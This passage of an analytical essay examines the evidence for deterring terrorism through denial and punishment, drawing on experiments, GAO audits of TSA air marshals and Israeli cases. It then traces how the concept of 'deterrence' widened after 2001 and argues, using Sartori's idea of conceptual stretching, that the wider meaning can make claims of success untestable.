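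This is also the main reason for caution about *Testing Deterrence by Denial* (Stein and Levi, 2023), which reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Stein and Levi reviewed experiments and similar studies from criminology, on individual offenders, gangs and mafias, rather than running their own experiment. They argued that denial would not simply move terrorism elsewhere. In their reading, physical protection and more guards can deter terrorists, while public surveillance is less effective.

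The argument from crime research rests on much better data. Crime is common enough for researchers to assign extra patrols to some streets at random and count offences on the streets nearby, but bombings are too rare for this. The studies also show that displacement is not inevitable, contrary to what many critics of barriers assume. But a burglar who finds a locked door may go home, because the burglary was only worth doing while it was easy. A group that has spent a year preparing an attack has much more reason to look for another target. The gangs and mafias in the review are organised more like terrorist groups, though most of them want money and a steady place to earn it.

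The evidence on terrorism suggests displacement. START (2012), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, concluded from studies of airport security that denial often changes the target or method without reducing a group's overall violence. Most of that evidence concerns measures that attackers could see and avoid. START also describes an argument that visibly varying the defences works better, because terrorists cannot be confident of success if they don't know what they will face. The same reasoning supports using air marshals, who travel undercover, so a hijacker who fears them cannot choose a flight without one.

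### Experiments with pretend attackers

Laboratory experiments let researchers observe a choice that real attackers make in secret. Kusumastuti, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Determinants of Target Shifting and Deterrence in an Analog Cyber‐Attack Game*, had 80 players make a total of 1,600 choices of target. A player had to get through three layers of defence to capture a target, and received a reward for succeeding or a penalty for failing.

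The targets were almost equally hard to capture overall, but one type was equally well defended at every layer, while the others had most of the difficulty at the first, second or third layer. To illustrate with invented numbers, a player with a 0.8 chance of getting through each layer succeeds about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A player with chances of 0.57, 0.95 and 0.95 also succeeds about 51% of the time, whatever the order of the layers.

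Players nevertheless avoided targets with the hardest first layer most, followed by those with equal layers. Kusumastuti and colleagues suggest that players fixed on the first probability and adjusted too little for the rest. The players may also have treated a failure at the last layer as a near miss and felt encouraged. If real attackers think this way, a government could deter more of them at no extra cost by moving guards from the inner doors to the entrance.

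The experiment is convincing about the order of the layers because the chance of success and the reward were nearly the same for every target. But it measured players' preferences among targets, which is closer to measuring displacement than giving up. Later work has used similar choices. In *Structural Complexities and Dependencies in Layered Security*, for instance, 366 participants chose among targets with one, two or three layers of security.

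The players may also not resemble terrorists. None of them risked prison or death, or had comrades who would call them cowards for withdrawing. Many experiments on crime and punishment have used students, and Khadjavi notes in *Deterrence works for criminals* that students are not the people such penalties are usually meant to deter. In his experiment in a German prison, inmates responded to the threat of punishment too. This makes the student results more believable for ordinary crime, but it is weaker evidence about people who have accepted that they will die in the attack and may not care about a penalty at all.

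A wargame is a better way to observe deterrence itself. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie 2026) describes a game called Tantalus in which players choose an action, receive any threats from other players, and may then change their minds. If a player plans an attack and drops it after a threat, the researchers have a record of both the intention and the decision. The data come from 394 games with 1,090 players. Threats were about as effective against planned cyberattacks as against conventional ones, although players made them much less often when they expected a cyberattack. Threats of cyber retaliation deterred less than threats of nuclear retaliation.

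In this design, the player was able to attack and had already chosen to, so the change of plan cannot be due to incapacity or lack of interest, two of the explanations that make real cases so hard to judge. However, players who know they can revise their first choice may make a bolder one than they otherwise would, which would inflate the number of successes. Booth and Reddie also acknowledge doubts about whether real policymakers would behave like players.

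Tantalus tested threats of punishment between states, but researchers could adapt it to test security measures. They could let players plan an attack on a station, then reveal that it has scanners and record who carries on, who switches to a market and who gives up. Including the option to give up would let researchers distinguish players who are deterred from terrorism altogether from those who are deterred only from one target, which they couldn't do if players could only choose among targets.

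### What the auditors accepted

Without measurements of deterrence, the TSA officials responsible for the air marshals told GAO that nobody had hijacked an American airliner since 2002, but they had no evidence that the marshals were the reason. Airlines had also reinforced their cockpit doors after 2001, and the TSA had taken over passenger screening, either of which could have prevented hijackings. The marshals' only performance index measured how well they met their targets for covering flights. This is an output in van Um and Pisoiu's terms, and the marshals could score perfectly on it even if terrorists didn't know about them.

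Other officials cited a 2014 article in an online al-Qaeda magazine that encouraged would-be attackers to avoid airports with a particular security measure. This is much better evidence, because it shows that someone writing for al-Qaeda had noticed the measure and expected it to hinder an attack. But the advice amounts to attacking a different airport, so it supports the claim that the measure protects the airports that have it, not that it reduces terrorism.

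GAO held that the TSA should try to measure deterrence despite the difficulty. It suggested simulations in which testers play would-be attackers, and cited guidance from the White House budget office that agencies could use substitute measures closely tied to the result they want. Researchers at CREATE, a government-funded centre for the study of terrorism risk, proposed changing the covert tests in which TSA staff try to get past security. If the testers could choose their own method of attack, the agency would learn which security measures they preferred to avoid. This would be cheap, but testers have to attack something, so these tests too would be better at showing whether attackers switch methods than whether they give up.

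The TSA had included money for deterrence research in its 2017 spending plan, but had put the request on hold for lack of funds. It went ahead with the research after the audit. Between 2018 and 2021 its analysts studied how adversaries change their plans in response to checkpoints, baggage screening and air marshals, and how the agency could influence those changes by making measures more visible, more frequent or less predictable. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security also studied whether anyone could measure the deterrent effect of dogs. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented and wrote that the TSA should now be better placed to understand its efforts to deter attacks (GAO, 2024).

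The recommendation asked the TSA to explore and pursue methods of assessing deterrence. Closing it means that the agency did so and used the results in its decisions, but does not show that air marshals deter anyone. In July 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the TSA still had no baseline goals for measuring how effective the marshals' everyday work was, according to Government Executive's *TSA hasn't assessed whether deploying air marshals to the border* (2024). The agency had been sending marshals to help at the Mexican border since 2019 and could not assess how their absence affected flight security.

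## How did the meaning of "deterrence" widen after 2001?

Supporters of the air marshals used "deterrence" in an ordinary sense, claiming that a would-be hijacker might worry about armed officers on board and give up. After 2001, scholars and defence officials also began to use the word for rewards, emergency planning, religious argument and the killing of militant leaders. Many of them thought that governments had come to equate deterrence with nuclear retaliation during the Cold War, and so overlooked other tools that could work against groups such as al Qaeda.

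### Influence alongside deterrence

The meaning of "deterrence" began to widen with a RAND study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had asked what al Qaeda's members valued and how the United States could put it at risk. Davis and Jenkins, the two researchers, concluded in 2002 that even a stretched definition of deterrence was too narrow to organise a strategy around. They proposed "influence" as the wider category and ranked its forms from the least violent to the most.

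The four lowest of Davis and Jenkins's ten rungs are to co-opt, to induce with rewards, to persuade and to dissuade. The next three are to deter by threat, by increasing risks and disruption, and by denial. The top three are to deter "next time" by punishing, defeating or crushing an enemy now. They used the word "deter" for six rungs, including the destruction of one group as a warning to others. Later authors also applied it to most of the four gentler rungs.

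Davis and Jenkins wanted to include the gentler measures because of how earlier terrorist campaigns had ended. They distinguished people who live for the struggle itself, whom a government usually has to eradicate or isolate, from people with practical political aims, who stop once they no longer need violence. Al Qaeda's leaders belonged to the first kind, but many people in the wider network belonged to the second. Force alone would not be enough for the second kind, because some of their grievances seemed legitimate to outsiders too and would produce new recruits. In the successful cases, governments had first crushed the immediate threat and then changed the conditions behind it, a step that a strategy made only of threats would leave out.

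They themselves suggested that a biological attack on the United States would become much less likely if everyone in the Middle East understood that a disease such as smallpox would spread back to the region and kill huge numbers of people there. They called this deterrence, although the harm would come from the disease and the United States would not have to threaten the attackers or do anything to them.

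### Threatening a cause

Trager and Zagorcheva would not have counted the smallpox warning as deterrence, because they required the deterrer itself to impose costs. In a footnote they regretted the need for another definition, but thought the existing ones were too tied to relations between states, left out either punishment or denial, or failed to separate deterrence from persuasion. They treated economic aid, democratisation and "winning hearts and minds" as strategies separate from deterrence that might also be useful.

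They widened the list of things a state could threaten. A group whose members will die for a cause may not fear prison or bombs, but it can still fear for the cause. Many groups that cooperate with international terrorists care most about a local conflict, and a powerful state can often change its outcome. Their main example was the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an armed group in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of the group's political goals, and could stop doing so if it helped al Qaeda or its Southeast Asian ally Jemaah Islamiah.

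Trager and Zagorcheva included political goals among the things a state could threaten because they thought this offered by far the best chance of breaking up the global network. If a state attacks every armed group regardless of what it does, the groups have every reason to help one another, but if it attacks only those that work with al Qaeda, each group has a reason not to.

"Deterrence" also came to include threats to respond to early preparations, such as recruiting or raising money, as well as to an attack itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful attack is worth 100 to a plotter. At the start he thinks it has a 10% chance of success, so the plan is worth 10 to him. A 20% chance of a punishment worth −60 lowers that value by 12, which is enough to stop him. A week before the attack, he thinks the chance of success is 70%, so the same threat only lowers the plan's value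 from 70 to 58, and he goes ahead. Even people willing to die in an attack that was sure to succeed may therefore be unwilling to begin a long project that will probably fail.

Trager and Zagorcheva also counted partial success as deterrence. For example, if a state tolerates small attacks but answers large ones by destroying much of a group's strength, the group may keep its attacks small so that it can go on fighting.

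### Rewards for holding back

The American military adopted a broad definition soon afterwards. US Strategic Command's *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006) defines deterrence as convincing adversaries not to threaten vital American interests "by means of decisive influence over their decision-making". Strategic Command, which was responsible for American nuclear forces, listed three ways to do this: denying benefits, imposing costs and encouraging restraint. The first two are denial and punishment. The third means persuading adversaries that holding back will lead to an outcome they can accept.

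Strategic Command began its argument for this third element with a weakness in the usual account of deterrence. An adversary may expect a net loss from attacking and still attack, because it expects to lose even more by doing nothing. In 1941 many senior Japanese officers knew that war with the United States would probably end in defeat, but Japan's leaders thought that losing access to raw materials, and with it the country's international standing, would be worse. A larger American threat might not have deterred Japan, because its leaders went to war to avoid what they expected to happen if they stayed at peace.

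In the railway example, bombing the station was worth 40 to the group and holding back was worth 10. If the government offers something that raises the value of holding back to 45, the group will not attack, even though nobody has posted a guard or threatened an air strike.

A defender can offer a benefit of this kind without giving up much. Strategic Command's example was India's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which gives Pakistan a reason not to use its own. India gives up little because its defence strategy does not depend on striking first. A defender can also reduce what an enemy loses by holding back, for instance by showing an enemy in a limited war that it is not about to overthrow him.

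Strategic Command cited the 1991 Gulf War as an example of all three methods used together. The United States wanted to stop Saddam Hussein from using chemical weapons against the forces liberating Kuwait. It deployed defences against his missiles, which reduced what he could gain from an attack. President George H. W. Bush warned him in a letter that Americans would demand "the strongest possible response", which many observers took as a hint at nuclear weapons. The coalition also made clear that it wanted only to free Kuwait, so Saddam could expect to survive if he held back.

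The 2006 definition still had limits. Strategic Command listed reassuring allies, dissuading potential adversaries and defeating enemies as separate activities that deterrence could support. It also accepted that deterrence might have little or no role where American aims left the adversary no acceptable outcome. Schaub thought the concept was much better than earlier official thinking because it compared the results the adversary expected from defying the threat with those it expected from complying.

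NSI's *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, another study for the US government, went further. It took up three questions and pieces of advice from a general, beginning with how to influence people "so that they choose to do what I want them to do". This covers getting people to act as well as to refrain, so it includes what Schelling called compellence.

### Leverage without weapons

By 2010 there was enough of this work for Knopf to review it as a new wave of deterrence research. He thought its most important result was to show the value of a broader concept of deterrence that included non-nuclear and even non-military leverage. He found proposals to deter through information and public argument especially innovative. He also thought that offering better peaceful alternatives to terrorism was compatible with a deterrence strategy, although the economist who proposed this had meant it to replace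 deterrence.

Many of the proposals he reviewed put pressure on third parties. Some would have threatened states whose nuclear material reached terrorists, and one would have held a state responsible for negligence. Such threats are appealing because a state with a nuclear stockpile has territory and a capital city to retaliate against, which a terrorist group may not have. That state can also secure its own uranium, which the state making the threat cannot do.

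Wilner's *Deterring the Undeterrable* argues that one state can restrain a terrorist group by threatening another state, as Turkey did with Syria. In the 1990s the Kurdish PKK attacked Turkey from bases in Syria, which tolerated the group but had little sympathy for it. Turkey massed troops on the border and threatened to invade. Syria then expelled the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, whom the Turkish authorities captured in Kenya in 1999. Strictly speaking, Turkey compelled Syria to act, which is different from deterring it.

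### Wilner's case for a broad definition

Wilner made the fullest argument for calling all of this deterrence. He called Davis and Jenkins's distinction between deterrence and influence "a little disingenuous", because deterrence had always been about influencing opponents. In his view, they had defined deterrence as narrowly as possible and then complained that it was too narrow.

Older scholarship supported his broad definition. In 1960 Schelling described deterrence as convincing a possible enemy that some actions were against his own interest, without mentioning punishment or nuclear weapons. In 1990 Huth and Russett observed that scholars usually left rewards out of the concept, though strict logic gave no reason to do so. On this reading, nuclear weapons made one method so prominent that people mistook it for the whole idea, and the broad definition restores the original meaning.

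Wilner also argued, on practical grounds, that if deterrence means threatening what an adversary values, deterring terrorists requires different tools. States usually fear for their territory, their economy and their survival. A terrorist group may own nothing worth bombing, but it cares about publicity, popular sympathy, religious legitimacy, the loyalty of its members and the success of its operations. Military force cannot threaten most of these. He thought governments had neglected the tools that could, in favour of measures that reduce a group's ability to attack.

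Wilner divided denial into three parts. One of them, defence, covers barriers and guards, as well as random patrols and spot checks that make attacks harder to plan. He writes that in Israel, the guards, blast-proof entrances and checkpoints that appeared during the Palestinian uprising had left bombers with few easy targets by 2004, and that suicide attacks eventually became less common.

Mitigation means limiting the damage an attack does to a society, through good emergency services, a robust economy and a public that carries on. Under the older definitions, this is defence rather than deterrence. Wilner counts it as deterrence, arguing that terrorists attack to produce effects. If a bombing kills people but the trains run the next morning and the government changes nothing, the next group has less reason to attack.

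Strategic hindrance means keeping a group from achieving its long-term goals, even if its individual attacks succeed. A government can help other states facing the same enemy, discourage them from making concessions, or support local groups that oppose the terrorists' programme. Wilner's example is the Palestinian campaign against Israeli civilians, which he thought had strengthened Israel's resolve without bringing a Palestinian state any closer. If enough militants conclude that violence isn't advancing their goals, they may turn to politics.

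### Arguing against the cause

Wilner himself added deterrence by delegitimization, which aims to change behaviour by undermining the political or religious justifications for an attack. He admitted that this was "far removed from the traditional concepts", but argued that it worked through the same comparison of costs and benefits.

He starts from the fact that even very violent groups justify what they do. Islamic law generally treats suicide as a sin, so al Qaeda needs religious rulings that make an exception for suicide bombers. It also depends on money, recruits and shelter from people who may be horrified by particular attacks. If a respected scholar rejects the rulings, a recruit has to consider that he may die a sinner, and the leaders have to consider that they may lose supporters.

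Wilner cited signs that al Qaeda took this seriously. After Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led its Iraqi branch, organised bombings in Amman in 2005 that killed more than 60 people, mostly Muslims, residents of his hometown called for his death. Ayman al-Zawahiri also rebuked him for alienating the wider Muslim public. In 2007 Sayyid Imam Sharif, an early al Qaeda ideologue known as Dr Fadl, published articles forbidding much of what the group did, and Zawahiri answered with a treatise. By 2008, according to Wilner, al Qaeda was spending half its airtime defending its legitimacy.

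The station example shows why he could treat mitigation and delegitimization as related to punishment. The group valued a successful bombing at 100 and gave itself an even chance. Suppose success is worth only 30, either because the city would recover so quickly or because the group's own supporters would be so angry. Attacking is then worth 15 − 10 = 5, less than the 10 for holding back. Guards reduce the chance of success, threats add a penalty, rewards make holding back more attractive, and mitigation and delegitimization make success less valuable. In each case the group could still attack but decides not to.

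Wilner counted targeted killings as punishment because of their effect on the people who remain, even though the person killed can no longer be deterred. Each killing shows that the state can find and reach its enemies, which he thought more convincing to terrorists than any declaration. During the uprising that began in 2000, Israel passed the names of wanted men to the Palestinian Authority, and some of them voluntarily entered custody to avoid being attacked.

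Wilner later extended delegitimization to disinformation and other hostile uses of information in a chapter of Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart's *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, a book that shares its title with the NSI study. For example, states could agree on norms of behaviour so that anyone who broke them would lose standing. He welcomed the field's continual expansion and wrote that deterrence "never goes stale because it never stops moving". But he kept one firm limit, writing that "Defeat is not deterrence" because a beaten enemy no longer has a choice.

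### Whole governments

In October 2022, the US Department of Defense's *National Defense Strategy* widened the official use of the word further by making "integrated deterrence" one of its three main approaches. The term covers every kind of warfare, every level of conflict, all instruments of national power and US alliances. Its stated aim is to reduce how much competitors think they would gain from aggression compared with restraint, which is close to the 2006 definition.

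The wider meaning mainly added to who does the deterring. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that the United States had powerful tools besides its armed forces, including its dominance of the global financial system and its political power, according to US Indo-Pacific Command. An adversary considering an invasion will think about its bank reserves and trade as well as enemy missiles, so a strategy that left finance and trade to other departments would omit part of the adversary's calculation. Allies matter because they also affect that calculation.

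Resilience also became a separate form of deterrence. The Department of Defense's *2022 NDS Fact Sheet* (2022) lists it alongside denial and imposing costs. In 2006, Strategic Command had treated it as part of denial, arguing that an enemy has less to gain from a surprise attack on the American homeland if the armed forces and the economy can keep working afterwards. In the fact sheet, the purpose of integrated deterrence is to "dissuade aggression", so an official description of deterrence now included dissuasion, the fourth rung of Davis and Jenkins's ladder.

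British policy moved in the same direction. According to *Modern Deterrence*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, NATO spent much of its history trying to deter a single threat, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. RUSI traces the phrase "modern deterrence" to the UK government's *National Security Capability Review* of March 2018. An earlier government strategy had already described deterrence as the starting point of defence and protection, in a passage on threats from states, terrorists and criminals, and promised to coordinate "all levers of national power".

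Britain developed its version because the threats had multiplied. The prime minister's foreword to the 2018 review mentioned the return of threats from states and a rise in cyberattacks by states and other groups. A tank division does little to discourage someone from spreading false stories or breaking into a hospital's computers, but a well-informed public and well-protected computers might. *Recasting Modern Deterrence*, by the army officer Gareth W, described an approach that covered state and non-state opponents and needed contributions from the whole of government. He supported using this range of tools but preferred to call the approach "preventive influence", a term he took from Knopf.

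### American politics since 2025

During Donald Trump's second term, American officials have applied the word "deterrence" to a still wider range of actions. Schendzielorz, who criticizes this change in *Nuclear euphemisms*, reports that officials described sending the National Guard into American cities as deterrence and spoke of deterring illegal migration. They said that deadly attacks on Venezuelan boats deterred drug smuggling, and described the bombing of Iranian military facilities as a way to "reestablish deterrence". The Pentagon, which Trump had renamed the Department of War in September 2025, put these and other subjects under the heading "Reestablishing Deterrence" in its review of the year.

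Americans have long argued over whether the death penalty deters murder, as Schendzielorz notes, so applying "deterrence" to crime or migration is not new in itself. He argues that politicians now use the word for many more subjects, and that they use it for attacks they have carried out, whereas Cold War politicians mostly used it for threats meant to prevent an attack.

The case for "reestablishing" deterrence by force is that another warning will not deter an adversary who has stopped believing a country's threats, so the country may have to use force once to make its later threats believable. Wilner explained the attacks of September 2001 in a similar way. He argued that Osama bin Laden expected little punishment after watching American forces leave Lebanon and Somalia following attacks, and seeing no response to the bombing of the USS Cole in 2000. Davis and Jenkins's ladder also included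 punishing an adversary to deter later attacks.

### The versions compared

Knopf's review covers many proposals, so it has no row in this table. The rows on modern deterrence and on American politics are based on accounts by Gareth W and Schendzielorz.

| Version | Is a threat communicated? | Does the target keep the ability to act? | Are rewards included? | What counts as success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
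| Davis and Jenkins, influence (2002) | On some rungs; not for co-opting or persuading | Not always, since the top rungs include crushing a group | Yes, but as influence, outside deterrence | The present threat is crushed and terrorism is less likely to return |
| Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) | Yes, openly or by implication | Yes | Yes, as the offer that goes with the threat | A group avoids a particular act or limits its violence |
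| US Strategic Command (2006) | Yes, together with reassurance | Yes; it chooses between acting and restraint | Yes, as benefits of restraint | The adversary decides not to threaten vital American interests |
| Wilner (2011) | Yes for punishment; delegitimization can work by argument | Yes for those being deterred; targeted killings remove others | Yes | Terrorists change whether, how or how violently they attack |
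| Department of Defense, integrated deterrence (2022) | Yes: aggression will cost more than it gains | Yes; it compares aggression with restraint | Not named, though making restraint more attractive would fit | Competitors see less to gain from aggression |
| British modern deterrence (2018) | Not always; resilience can work without one | Not set as a condition | Not named, but included in "preventive influence" | Opponents leave the existing situation alone |
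| US political uses (since 2025) | Often through the use of force itself | Not those killed; others do | Not in the reported examples | Others hold back from smuggling, migration or attacks |

Wilner also suggested how researchers might recognise success against terrorists. They would start from a group's statements and doctrine, then show that a specific measure had changed how often or how skilfully the group attacked. He also listed changes in the group's weapons, infrastructure, recruitment and leadership as signs to look for.

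## Does the wider meaning make claims of success untestable?

Wilner's signs of success included changes in a group's weapons and leadership. A government that had killed the leaders and destroyed the weapons would see the same changes, even if the remaining members were as willing to attack as before. Whether that counts as successful deterrence depends on how the word is defined. After 2001 its meaning widened so much that a claim of success can be hard to disprove.

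### Ten attacks that did not happen

Suppose a government learns for certain, years later, why ten planned attacks never took place. The groups planning them dropped two for fear of reprisal, one because guards had made failure likely, one after clerics condemned it, and one after talks changed the leaders' aims. Police arrested the plotters in three cases. The last two never happened because the bomb-maker had died in an air strike.

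| What counts as deterrence | Successes |
|---|---|
| Punishment only | 2 of 10 |
| Punishment and denial | 3 of 10 |
| The same, plus delegitimization | 4 of 10 |
| The same, plus inducements (rewards for holding back) | 5 of 10 |
| The same, plus reduced capacity | 10 of 10 |

The success rate rises from 20% to 100%, although nobody has discovered a new fact or prevented another attack. Two ministers who agree on all the facts could give parliament success rates that differ by a factor of five.

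Under any of the first four definitions, an official who claims ten successes is wrong, and a researcher can prove it from the record. Under the fifth, she is wrong only about attacks that the government had no part in stopping, such as one that fell through because a courier missed a train. Her claim is still testable, but it means only that something the government did prevented the attacks, though her listeners will probably think that ten groups were afraid.

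The difference matters once the government uses the figure to make a decision, because knowing only that deterrence succeeded ten times out of ten is not enough to predict what any particular measure would do. Two of the ten attacks would have gone ahead if the government had never threatened reprisals, and one would have gone ahead without the guards. Stronger threats would have no effect on the group that lost its bomb-maker, which still wants to attack and may do so once it has trained another.

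Claims of success become untestable when officials combine the widest definition with a generous view of partial success, such as Wilner's or Trager and Zagorcheva's. Suppose an eleventh attack goes ahead and kills four people, and the minister says that without deterrence it would have killed forty. He may be right. But if officials count every prevented attack as a success, whatever prevented it, and every completed attack as a success as long as someone can imagine a worse one, no outcome could show that the policy had failed.

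### How a concept stretches

The name for this problem, "conceptual stretching," comes from Sartori's (1970) *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*. He complained that his colleagues were applying Western political terms to more and more countries by letting the terms become vague.

A word's extension is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the set of properties a thing must have for the word to apply. As one grows, the other usually shrinks. For example, "civil service" fits only societies with a formal state. "Administration" fits more societies and "staff" fits still more, but someone who learns that a ruler had a staff learns very little about how he governed.

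Sartori accepted general terms. A scholar can make a term cover more cases by openly removing one of its properties, and the remaining properties stay as precise as before. Mair (2008) describes this as lightening concepts so that they can travel farther. Scholars stretch a term when they add cases without admitting that they have removed a property, so readers can no longer tell which properties the new cases have.

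The guards fit the definition of deterrence used here. Including the talks means dropping the requirement that the group expected an attack to fail or bring losses, and requiring only that it held back because of something the government did. Including the dead bomb-maker also means dropping the requirements that the group was able to attack and decided not to. The resulting concept is prevention, which is useful as a general concept but already has a name. Calling it deterrence stretches the word, because listeners will still assume that somebody decided not to attack.

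Sartori also thought that a useful concept has to exclude something. He criticised a theory that explained politics through the activity of groups without specifying what was not a group. A concept like that "always applies by definition", so no observation can show whether it fits the world. Even the widest use of "deterrence" still excludes some cases, such as that of the courier who missed his train, but it excludes almost nothing once the generous view of partial success is added.

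Sartori insisted that researchers have to form a concept before they can count anything with it. One Israeli study uses the word "deterrent" for imprisoning and injuring attackers, so a reviewer who averaged the results of every study reporting a "deterrent" effect on terrorism would mix the effects of fear with those of physically preventing people from attacking. The average would look precise but have no clear meaning.

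### Categories without a common property

Sartori's rule can also be too strict. Collier and Mahon (1993), in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, showed this with six imaginary cases and six attributes. Each case lacks a different attribute and has the other five. A researcher who starts with the first case defines the category by that case's five attributes. Each later case lacks one of those five, so she removes that attribute from the definition. After the sixth case she has none left and abandons the category. Yet any two cases share four attributes. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called this pattern family resemblance, because relatives can look alike without having one feature that they all share.

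Other categories, which Collier and Mahon call radial, have a central example with partial versions around it. A mother in the full conventional sense gives birth to a child, raises it and is married to its father. A birth mother or a stepmother has only some of these properties. Similarly, political scientists use "electoral democracy" for countries that hold competitive elections but lack many other democratic institutions. Readers can tell from the adjective that something is missing, so "democracy" can cover more countries without misdescribing them.

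This is a good defence of part of the wider meaning. In five of the ten cases, the group was able to attack, somebody outside it changed what it expected or wanted, and it decided not to. These cases clearly resemble one another, and a phrase such as "deterrence by delegitimization" shows how one of them differs from the standard case of a threatened reprisal.

The argument does not apply to the other five. The arrested plotters and the group without a bomb-maker never decided to stop. They resemble the rest only in that a government acted and no attack followed. Collier and Mahon ask researchers to justify a loose category by explaining how its attributes belong together, and it is hard to see what explanation would cover both a commander who holds back out of fear and a group that cannot attack because its bomb-maker is dead.

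Qualifiers also help only if people keep using them. If a ministry writes "deterrence by incapacitation" in a report but the minister says only "deterrence" in a speech, listeners won't know that the word is being used in its wider sense.

Collier and Mahon add that a theory of categories cannot replace knowledge of the cases. For example, if the leaders called off the plot that the clerics condemned because they were afraid of losing supporters, they were weighing the consequences, much as they would with a reprisal. If the bomber came to believe that the attack was a sin, he no longer wanted to carry it out, which is closer to changed intent. Similarly, the government's promises in the talks were an inducement if the group would go back to bombing as soon as the government broke them; otherwise, the group's aims had changed.

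### Where the critics draw the line

Scholars who think the term has become muddled object to different parts of it. Sin mainly objects to treating defeat as deterrence. A state may be trying to destroy a group while also deterring it from acquiring chemical weapons, and he counts only the second effort as deterrence. By this standard, an official who counted the arrests and the air strike as deterrence would have to show that they influenced someone who was still free to act. But Sin defends the wider framework, including delegitimization and pressure on third parties, and blames the problems on how people apply it.

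Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, are more worried about "deterrence by denial", which they argue has become an umbrella term for measures with little in common. One account they cite, of "offensive deterrence", describes taking away an adversary's ability to choose "by making it impossible for the adversary to act at all". This is the opposite of deterrence as most people understand it. They propose separating denial from deterrence altogether. They define denial as frustrating an adversary's military power, in which they include terrorist attacks, and classify it by when and where it happens.

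| Kind of denial | What the defender does | Which of the ten attacks fit |
|---|---|---|
| Capability elimination | Removes the means to attack | The two that needed the dead bomb-maker, and any arrests early in a plot |
| Operational paralysis | Stops attackers before they reach the target | Any arrests on the way to the target |
| Tactical degradation | Makes the attack less effective at the target | The one that guards discouraged |
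| Strategic effect reduction | Makes even a successful attack achieve little | None |

Zilincik and Sweijs also suggest why these differences might affect behaviour. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat risk, most people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A group that is about to lose its weapons may therefore be more likely to fight than a group that expects its attacks to achieve little. If so, an overall success rate for "denial" would combine measures that calm a group with measures that provoke it. Zilincik and Sweijs think emotions such as fear and disappointment explain even more than prospect theory does, but their article is conceptual and tests neither idea.

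Their scheme only partly solves the problem. It sorts measures by time and place, so it does not show whether anyone changed their mind. For example, they list the delegitimization of terrorist groups under capability elimination because it reduces the supply of recruits, whereas Wilner saw it as a way to change a group's calculations. Both effects are possible, but only a change in the group's calculations is deterrence.

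The line between denial and punishment is also unclear. In *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs*, Lupovici (2023) argues that denial takes very different forms and overlaps with punishment, and he places inflicting costs between the two.

De Spiegeleire, Holynska and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reimagining Deterrence*, a study for the Dutch government, that the problem is the word "deterrence" itself, because it combines an aim, stopping someone from doing something, with a means, fear. They separate the two in a grid of four boxes, based on whether the aim is to get someone to act or not to act, and whether the means is rewards or threats. Deterrence fills only one box, the use of threats to get someone not to act. They prefer "dissuasion" as the name for the general aim of getting someone not to act.

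"Dissuasion" would work fairly well for the ten attacks. It covers the reprisals, the guards and the talks, and also the clerics if the leaders were afraid of losing supporters. It leaves out the arrests and the air strike, because nobody persuaded those plotters of anything. Its main drawback is that it already has other meanings in this field, where US Strategic Command and Davis and Jenkins both treated it as separate from deterrence. "Influence", the term Davis and Jenkins preferred, is too broad to help with counting successes. It includes even crushing an enemy, so the total could easily return to ten.

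### Deterrence operations in Israel

Israeli officials have applied the word "deterrence" to fighting itself. According to *Article Review 82* (Bar-Joseph, 2017), the Israeli scholar Dmitry Adamsky asked why Israel calls its use of force in low-intensity conflicts "deterrence operations", and how it came to think this way. Adamsky later wrote a book on Russian ideas about deterrence, which also differ from Western ones, according to *How Can “Deterrence à la Russe” Explain Israel’s October 7 Failure?* (Rakov, 2025). A country that uses the word in its own way is not necessarily stretching it, but a researcher who compares an Israeli success with an American one needs to check that both governments mean the same thing.

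Scholars have applied the theory of cumulative deterrence to Israel. As Sin describes it, a state fights a series of successful campaigns, and its enemy learns from each one that it is unlikely to win. On this view, another round of fighting does not show that deterrence has failed, since the enemy may learn the same lesson from it. The theory could still be wrong, for example if the rounds became more frequent or deadlier over time, but anyone testing it has to say in advance what pattern would count against it.

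In *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial* (2017), Kirchofer gave deterrence by denial a significant part of the credit for the "mostly quiet" border between Israel and Gaza. He observed that Hamas still had plenty of rockets and still wanted to destroy Israel. This makes his claim better than most claims of success, because it gives reasons to reject the explanations that Hamas could no longer attack or no longer wanted to. He had less to say against the possibility that Hamas was waiting for a better opportunity.

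Kirchofer could still be right about 2017 even though Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, because a threat can work for years and then stop working. But the attack shows that we can infer little about the future from a claim of deterrence unless it specifies how long the effect should last. INSS's *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?* quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, who called deterrence "an elusive concept" when he wondered what the 2021 operation in Gaza would achieve.

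The Israeli research centre Molad draws the more radical conclusion that Israel would do better to stop thinking in terms of deterrence. It accepts that deterrence once helped persuade the Arab world to live with Israel in its 1948 borders. But it argues that Israel has long confused different kinds of deterrence and now uses the idea to make its neighbours accept the status quo with the Palestinians. Part of this is a political argument about what Israel should want, but the claim about confusion could be right even if there were nothing wrong with Israel's aims.

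### What the defenders reply

Defenders of the wider meaning can answer that real measures seldom work in only one way. Swan quotes a description of threats of punishment and denial as "distinct but overlap[ping]", and the railway example shows how they can overlap. In that example, success was worth 100, failure −20 and holding back 10, with even odds of success. Suppose armed guards cut the chance of success to 40% and also shoot back, so that the group loses 60 if it fails. Attacking is then worth 40 − 36 = 4, less than the 10 from holding back, so the group stays at home. The group would still have attacked if the guards had only lowered the chance of success (40 − 12 = 28) or only increased the loss from failure (50 − 30 = 20), so both the denial and the added loss were necessary.

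Arguing over which single label fits the guards would be pointless, and Lupovici's category between denial and punishment seems useful here. But the reply does not justify a total of ten. An analyst can report that two mechanisms worked together. She can also report that she cannot tell whether a wave of arrests frightened people or only removed them.

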